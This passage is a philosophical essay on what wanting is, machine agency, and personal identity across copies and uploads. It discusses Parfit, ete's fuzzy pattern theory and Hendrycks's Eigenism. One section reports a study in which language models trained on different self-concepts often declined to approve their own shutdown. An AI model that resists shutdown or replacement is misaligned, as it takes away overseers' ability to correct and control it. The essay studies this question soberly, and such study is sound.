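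Folk psychology leaves a great deal unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, learning, and how someone can catch a ball while running. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and its scope has even shrunk, because people used to explain the behavior of storms and rivers by attributing wants to them. It also doesn't connect with the rest of science the way chemistry connects with physics.

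The complaint about sleep is weak. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that folk psychology need not explain everything the mind does. If wants don't cause sleep, a theory of wants doesn't need to explain it.

The devaluation experiments answer much of the rest, because they gave the idea of wanting a kind of support that phlogiston never had. Adams and Dickinson started from the ordinary idea that an animal acts because it wants something and has learned how to get it, and derived a prediction that the rival theory denied. They also found a limit to the idea, since well-practised rats no longer act that way. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Balleine later connected this distinction to the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Rats with damage to the inner part of the upper striatum kept pressing after devaluation even with limited training, while rats with damage to the outer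 part stayed sensitive to devaluation even with long training.

Ascribing wants also predicts behaviour well, as Dennett stressed. Churchland can answer that false theories sometimes predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did even though it had the sun going round the Earth. But the planets Ptolemy described do exist, even though he was wrong about how they move. Similarly, people could have wants even if folk psychology is wrong about what wants are like.

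A popular objection to Churchland is that he refutes himself, because he seems to believe that there are no beliefs and to want people to agree that nobody wants anything. Churchland replies with a parody in which someone who thinks that living things need a vital spirit tells a sceptic, "If you were right, you would have no vital spirit, so you would be dead, and your words would mean nothing." This assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which is what the sceptic denies. The charge of self-refutation likewise assumes that nobody can assert anything without beliefs and wants. Churchland still needs to explain what assertion is, if it isn't the expression of a belief, but that gap makes his theory incomplete rather than self-contradictory.

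Alex Rosenberg argues instead from physics in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), holding that physics fixes all the facts and rules out purposes. He also denies that one lump of matter can be about another. A red octagon by the road is about stopping only because drivers take it that way. If neurons in Nora's brain are about Paris because other neurons take them that way, then those other neurons must themselves be about Paris, which needs explaining in turn.

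The regress starts only if a state needs an interpreter to be about something. The visual state in Dretske's bird represents red pellets because of how it came to cause pecking, so nothing in the bird has to interpret it. Physics might also determine all the facts, including facts about wants, even though wants appear in no law of physics.

Rosenberg's example of the frog that snaps at pellets gives him a better argument. If neither selection nor learning settles whether the frog's brain state is about flies or about small dark things, then perhaps no brain state is about exactly one thing. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that there are no wants. The customer in Dennett's example, for instance, wanted baked beans without wanting any particular number of them.

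### Swapped photographs

Psychologists have also given people reason to doubt their own accounts of what they want. For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

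People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. People who missed a swap explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

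Nick Chater, a psychologist, uses such findings in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) to argue that people have no hidden store of wants to consult. In his view, when people are asked what they want, their brains improvise an answer, much as a novelist makes up a character's motives. Their answers seem consistent because each one draws on earlier ones.

The photographs alone don't show this much, because someone may prefer one face, fail to notice a swap, and then invent a reason without having invented the original preference. The faces also mattered very little to the people choosing them. But Hall and colleagues got similar results in 2010 with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed less than a third of the swaps. And in a later study of faces, people who had been given the face they rejected became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again, so at least some preferences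 change to fit the reasons people give for them.

Other preferences are more stable than Chater's picture suggests. Over two years, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) offered about 1,400 people choices between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. The overall pattern of choices didn't change, and individuals' choices in different years were correlated, although some people changed considerably. In 2005, Douglas Low and colleagues reviewed 66 long-term studies and found that people's interests in different kinds of work become much more stable between the ages of 18 and 22, and stay that way for the next two decades.

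Chater can explain this stability by precedent, but if Nora's earlier choices left traces in her brain that reliably send her to the kettle, those traces do most of what a want is supposed to do. Chater's argument is stronger against the idea that people can learn what they want by looking inward. It also doesn't apply to Balleine's rats, which changed their behavior without giving reasons for it.

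### Which machines would have wants?

Butlin and the philosopher Nicholas Shea have asked which mechanisms an artificial system would need. Butlin's 2022 paper starts from a problem for Dretske. AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, learns to answer "panda" because some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions for acting, as the bird does, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

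Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks *instrumental* behaviour because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, used the formula for $\delta$ to learn which moves would make high scores possible later, even if they earned no points immediately. It made those moves because of what they led to, which Butlin considers enough for a minimal kind of agency.

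By the standard of the devaluation experiments, however, DQN acts from habit. If a programmer made some prize in the game worthless, DQN would go on collecting it until experience had changed its stored values. A program that worked out the consequences of each move in advance could stop at once, if it had information about the change. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan used this difference in 2005 to model habits and goal-directed actions in animals. A machine can therefore be an agent in Butlin's minimal sense and still fail the test of whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or out of habit.

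Butlin thinks that having desires takes more than being an agent. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains his view using the "generative agents" of Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), 25 characters in a simulated town. A language model chooses what each character does, based on a stored list of its memories and goals. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that such systems have desires on nearly all the leading theories. Butlin agrees that they are agents, and that they represent their goals more explicitly than many animals do. But he thinks a system with desires must also meet two conditions. It must choose its actions by practical reasoning, so that a choice counts as a mistake if it doesn't serve the goal. It must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, for example by dropping one that keeps frustrating the others. The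 designers gave the characters their goals, and the characters reflect on their memories but not on their goals.

The second condition may be necessary for having a desire, or it may just be typical of adult humans. A newborn didn't acquire its wish for warmth by reflection either. Butlin could point out that the baby's wants will change as it learns what satisfies it, whereas the characters' goals will not.

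The reasoning condition is hard to check from outside because a language model, which learns to predict text, might write what a person with a certain goal would write without itself working toward that goal. In his 2026 slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks which internal states of several systems could be experiences that feel good or bad, if the systems were conscious. He compares DQN's action values to feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of evaluating actions. The network that AlphaGo uses to evaluate possible future positions is a better candidate, since its evaluations feed into further thinking about what to do. To the claim that only living, self-maintaining things have the interests needed for such experiences, he replies that animals have good and bad experiences about events outside themselves, such as reproduction, and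 that a machine could replicate the processes inside the animal.

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, agrees that it matters whether wants fit together, but treats this fit as part of what makes something an agent. If we ascribe wants to a system from the intentional stance, those wants will be somewhat coherent, because only fairly coherent behaviour supports the ascription. But if wants are real states inside the system, each with its own content, nothing guarantees that they will work together.

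In a summary of the paper from April 2026, Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. Without a fairly steady way of weighing one against the other, they may hold back one moment to keep their friends' respect and gorge themselves the next, ending up with neither a good meal nor much respect. A delivery robot might have the same trouble if it turned back to charge whenever its battery seemed more urgent and set off again whenever the parcel did. It could calculate perfectly at every step and still run out of power before delivering the parcel. Shea thinks the danger grows as systems get better at pursuing goals, because they have more ways to undo their own work. He therefore proposes that a system is more of an agent the more sophisticated its means of keeping its goals consistent.

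He doesn't require perfect consistency, because that would rule out people. A smoker who wants to quit has conflicting wants, but they affect each other. She hides the cigarettes, bargains with herself and feels annoyed when she gives in. Radioman's urge to turn on radios isn't connected to anything else he cares about, which is probably why it seems so unlike a want.

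## Can a pattern want its own survival?

People want some things for themselves, above all to go on living. That want is satisfied if they are still alive later, so what they want depends on what makes someone in the future the same person. Having the same matter can't be the answer if Wiener was right to compare a body to a flame, which keeps its form while its matter changes. Perhaps someone who wants to go on living wants their pattern to continue, but a pattern, unlike a stone, can continue in two places at once.

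### A traveller to Mars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who travels to Mars by machine. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. The record reaches Mars by radio three minutes later, and a second machine there builds an exact copy of him out of new matter. The copy, whom Parfit calls the Replica, remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

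After many such trips, the man tries a new scanner that leaves his body intact. He walks out of the cubicle on Earth and can talk by video to his Replica on Mars. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. The Replica promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish the book he is writing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case.

The man and the Replica are exactly alike, but they seem to be two people. If the man pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing.

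The case separates wants that normally go together. The man wants his children looked after and his book finished, and the Replica can do both as well as he could. He also wants to watch the children grow up, and it is unclear whether this will happen. Someone who loves them and remembers their births will be watching, but the man on Earth will be dead. Until now, nothing in his life had required him to want one of these outcomes rather than the other, just as nothing in the torpedo's ordinary behaviour showed whether it was pursuing the ship or the noise.

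Parfit is a *reductionist* about people. He thinks a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or anything else added. He compares people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even if we know everything that happened. Parfit calls this an "empty question", and he thinks "Am I about to die?" could sometimes be empty too.

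Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, describes a patient who has half their brain replaced with silicon circuits. Most people feel that the patient either will or won't be the one who wakes up. For a reductionist, once we know how much of the patient's memory, character and body carries over, there is nothing more to find out.

In the cases that interest Parfit, mainly a person's psychology carries over. Two people, or one person at two times, are *connected* if one remembers what the other experienced, carries out what the other intended, or still has the other's beliefs and desires. A woman of fifty has few such connections to herself at twenty, but she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, who was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back. Parfit calls such an overlapping chain *continuity* and uses "Relation R" for connectedness,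 continuity or both. On his view, a future person is me if that person is R-related to me and nobody else is.

Parfit doesn't think the cause of the relation matters. He compares the Replica to an artificial eye that reliably gives a blind person the visual experiences they used to have. He thinks this would be just as good as ordinary sight, even if someone refused to call it seeing.

### A double success

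Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. Weir sets out the argument by replacing Parfit's example of teletransportation to Mars with a machine that can destroy Nora's body and transfer her psychology to a computer.

1. If the machine makes one upload, A, then A is R-related to Nora and nobody else is, so A is Nora.
2. If it makes two, A and B, they can't both be Nora. If A were Nora and B were Nora, A would be B, but they are on different computers and can think different thoughts.
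3. Neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is Nora, and Nora no longer exists.
4. Yet making B does nothing to A, or to the way A's memories and plans come from Nora's.
5. So if identity were what mattered, Nora should welcome one upload and dread two as she dreads death.

Parfit finds this absurd, asking "how can a double success be a failure?" If a single upload is as good as survival, the same relation to A must be as good when B also exists, even though A is then no longer Nora. So what matters is Relation R. In *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* (1976), Parfit calls the importance of identity purely derivative. People care about identity because in ordinary life it comes with the relation that they have reason to care about.

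David Lewis tried to keep identity by saying that two people were there all along, sharing one body until the machine separated them, so both survive. But suppose somebody then destroys B's computer. One of the two people has died, although A is still R-related to both of them as they were before the transfer. Back then, they shared a single brain and a single state of wanting to live. It is unclear whether each got what they wanted, because that state can't have been a want for A's future in one of them and for B's in the other. According to Weir, Lewis conceded that in such a case one could rationally want only that somebody be continuous with oneself, not that this person be oneself.

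### Being yourself by degrees

If survival depends on resemblance and connection, it can come in degrees. In the LessWrong post *The Fuzzy Pattern Theory of Identity*, ete proposes that "I" is a fuzzy concept centred on the current me. On this view, a future being is me to the degree that it resembles me in the ways I now value. If a machine turned Nora into a hippopotamus with all her memories and ways of responding, she would probably consider the hippopotamus more herself than a human body with her face but none of her memories. An Olympic athlete might disagree, because they care more about having a particular body.

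ete gives no formula, but a weighted average shows how the theory could work. Let $v_k$ be how much someone values feature $k$ of themselves, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $s_k(x)$ be how closely a future being $x$ resembles them in that feature, from 0 to 1. Then

$$m(x)=\sum_k v_k\,s_k(x).$$

Suppose a runner gives weights of 0.4 to memories, 0.2 to character and 0.4 to body, while a novelist gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If each is uploaded with all their memories and character but no body, the runner's upload is 0.6 the runner and the novelist's is 0.9 the novelist.

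This fits how people talk after an injury or a religious conversion. It also makes survival oddly easy. If a hypnotist gave the runner the novelist's weights just before the upload, the figure would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, even if the upload's memories and circuits were the same. A dying man who came to value nothing in himself except his love of chess would live on in every chess enthusiast. ete could reply that each figure is relative to the values someone has when they ask, so the runner's two answers don't conflict. That is consistent, but it means that a change in values can help someone survive as much as medical treatment can.

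The opposite case seems worse. A man who despises himself and values none of his own features gives the formula no weights, so by the formula nobody tomorrow is him to any degree. Yet if he has a dental appointment tomorrow, he is right to expect that it will hurt him.

### The self and its values

The theory also creates a problem for grounding wants in the self. To find out what Nora wants, we seem to need to identify the physical pattern that is Nora first, and then look at what it does, what it has learned or what it evolved to do. But if her values determine which patterns are Nora, we have to know what she wants before we can identify the pattern.

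Joseph Butler raised a similar objection in the eighteenth century to John Locke, who had explained identity by memory. Butler thought that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and can't explain it. Parfit answers by defining *quasi-memory*, which is like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been. She is quasi-remembering what Paul saw. Since quasi-memory doesn't presuppose that the person remembering had the original experience, Parfit can use it to explain identity without circular reasoning.

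The answer is simpler for wants. Suppose the surgeons also copied Paul's want to go back to Venice into Jane's brain. Jane would now go to the travel agent because of it, so it would be her want, wherever it came from. We can tell whose want it is by seeing which body it moves, without knowing what Jane values or which future people she would count as herself.

We can therefore break the circle by defining the self in two steps. First, a physical system exists now and has wants. Second, those wants determine which past and future beings it counts as "me". Similarly, the founders of a club can write a rule for who may belong to it later because they exist before the rule and don't depend on it.

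A commenter on ete's post made nearly this distinction, between the "containing I" and the "fuzzy I" it contains, and complained that ete had explained only the fuzzy one. ete answered that the current me is a snapshot, a physical thing that includes a rough representation of itself.

A snapshot is too short to want anything, though. Even the chemical memory of *E. coli* takes a few seconds to work, and on Dretske's theory a thirsty rat's want for water depends on what it has learned over many trials. A system that wants something must therefore last for a while, and if its values determined which moments belonged to it, the account would be circular again. Physical connections can determine this instead, because the rat's neurons go on affecting one another, inside one skin and with one blood supply, whatever the rat values.

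So the circularity is harmless, but the fuzzy theory then explains less. While it may describe which futures people think of as their own, it can't also explain what has the wants.

A smoker who is trying to quit values her health but also craves cigarettes, and a defender of the theory still has to decide which of these counts towards how much of her will be left if she quits. If only the values that are "really hers" count, the defender must explain "really hers" without referring to the self that the values were supposed to mark out. Counting all her wants avoids that problem, but then giving up an unwanted habit makes her a little less herself.

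*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) also distinguishes the self from the system that has it. Yoshizawa and Kanai identify a "functional self" by its present contents, such as beliefs, goals and memories held as one's own, and by what those contents do, regardless of how they arose. Two copies of an AI agent could then have the same self, but Yoshizawa and Kanai count each copy as a separate candidate for welfare, because things can go well or badly for each. They add that copies with the same contents have the same interests. This is easier to accept for an interest in finishing a book than for an interest in survival. If the man and his Replica both needed an operation and a surgeon had time for only one, each would want to be the one saved.

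### Copies of a language model

People can't yet copy themselves, but anyone with a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can run copies of it on many machines. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights and would end when no copy of those weights remained. Others learned that they were one running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no value judgments and no preferences about any of this.

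Hao and Ho then told each version about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was "me". They also asked whether the model would approve its own shutdown, including the deletion of its weights on that system, if another deployment took over its work. The table gives the average percentage of yes answers.

| What "I" referred to in training | The identical deployment is me | Approve shutdown if it takes over | Approve shutdown if an unrelated system takes over |
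|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 |

The versions that identified with their weights answered much as Parfit would, and those that identified with a running process answered like a traveller who thinks the scanner will kill him. All these choices were hypothetical, and no model could protect or copy itself. The models were also trained on statements of when each "I" would end, so a model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which characters resist their end. The answers are therefore weak evidence that any model wanted to survive.

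They do show influence in the opposite direction from ete's theory, since here the account of the self came first and the preferences followed. In a person, each could shape the other over the years. This wouldn't be circular, because each change would depend on an earlier state of the other.

### How much to care

If identity isn't what matters, people may have to change how they care about their own futures. *Will it be me?* (2020) describes three usual responses. Some philosophers keep looking for a theory of identity that would justify self-concern, some accept that self-concern can extend to other people, and some recommend giving it up.

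John Perry argues in *The Importance of Being Identical* (1976) that people care about themselves because it is useful. Nora has projects, and her future self is usually the person best placed to continue them, so she has reason to keep that person alive and well. *The practical importance of personal identity* gives a related explanation, that people ordinarily have direct control only over themselves. Nora can get herself to the dentist just by deciding to go, but she has to persuade her sister to go.

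Both explanations fit the Branch-Line Case quite well, because the Replica will finish the book and act on decisions the man made before the scan. They are less convincing about pain, because Nora would dread an agonising afternoon next week even if it interfered with none of her projects and she could do nothing about it.

As Weir explains, Parfit allows that it makes sense to care whether someone will have one's memories and carry out one's plans, but he thinks this concern should be weaker than the usual concern for one's own survival, and should shrink as these psychological connections weaken. Parfit found it consoling to stop believing in a deeper self. He wrote that holding the belief had been like moving through a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he gave it up.

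Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns graded concern into a formula meant for both AIs and people. An agent's self-interest is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's pattern each of them carries:

$$S=\sum_i c_i\,w_i .$$

Here $w_i$ is the wellbeing of individual $i$ and $c_i$ is their connectedness to the agent. Individuals who carry the same piece of the pattern share the credit for it equally, so copying doesn't multiply self-interest. Hendrycks compares deleting spare copies to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*.

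Consider the Branch-Line Case, ignoring the few memories that the two men don't share. Each carries the whole pattern, so each has a connectedness of $\tfrac12$. If the Replica's wellbeing is 10 and the dying man's is 2, then

$$S=\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(2)=6 .$$

When the man on Earth dies, the Replica's connectedness rises to 1 and $S$ rises to 10. Because the formula averages over copies, it implies that dying at once would better serve the man's self-interest, even though his last days are worth living. Hendrycks says that there may be better measures of connectedness. A measure that didn't divide connectedness among copies would avoid this result, but it would also let people greatly increase their $S$ by mass-producing copies of themselves.

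Weir raises a more general worry about transhumanism. Transhumanists want to go on living, and they hope that technology will let people live far longer, in some versions by moving their minds into computers. When someone doubts that the upload would be the same person, they tend to answer that a person is only a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, writes that "I am principally a pattern that persists in time." But if Parfit is right, this answer removes the usual reason for wanting to survive. Transhumanists could instead believe in a deeper self, but then they would have to explain why that self would follow the pattern into a computer.

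Ernest Sosa thinks that someone who learns from Parfit that survival is the continuation of a pattern without branches should start to value that continuation, not stop valuing survival. Similarly, someone who loves cubes but has never cared about solids with six square faces should start to care about such solids on learning that they are the same thing, not stop loving cubes. Weir answers that people who value amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably value it less when they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz.

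Which example fits depends on why people wanted to survive. Mark Johnston holds that ordinary self-concern never rested on a theory of deep selves, so losing the theory doesn't undermine it. He thinks that in strange cases such as double uploading, people can reasonably extend the same concern to someone who isn't them. His claim about ordinary self-concern seems right for much of what Nora looks forward to. She wants to see her sister in the spring, and that wish didn't come from a belief in an indivisible soul. Weir objects that transhumanists can't set the strange cases aside, because uploading is one of them. This is a good objection to transhumanists, but it doesn't affect Nora's wish to see her sister.

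Dread may be different, because when the man on Earth worries that *he* won't be there, he seems to be worrying about a further fact that, on Parfit's view, doesn't exist. It would be reasonable for him to worry less about that, if he can.

### Where the wish comes from

ete suggests that evolution gave creatures a sense of identity because brains learn best from rewards that come quickly. A squirrel that buries a nut in autumn gets nothing for it until winter, far too late to reinforce the digging. A creature that thinks of the one who will be hungry in winter as "me" can be moved now by a reward that it will get then. This is plausible for people, though a squirrel may manage with instinct alone. Copying can start without an aim, and among creatures that copy themselves, those that look after their futures tend to leave more descendants.

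This doesn't settle whether Nora has a reason to go on living. Selection would have favoured her wish to live whether or not her life had anything good in it, so the wish is poor evidence that it does. The wish isn't evidence that her life has nothing good in it, either. Selection also helps to explain why parents love their children, and few parents conclude from this that they have no reason to care for them.

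Followers of David Hume hold that no desire is irrational in itself, so for them Nora's desire to live can be reason enough to look both ways before crossing the road, however she came to have it. Parfit disagrees, since he thinks some patterns of concern are irrational and provide no reasons for acting. Nora would then need to say what is worth living for, such as her sister's company or unfinished work, and she can't learn that from the history of her species. That history also doesn't show that hunger strikers, who want something more than they want to live, are mistaken.
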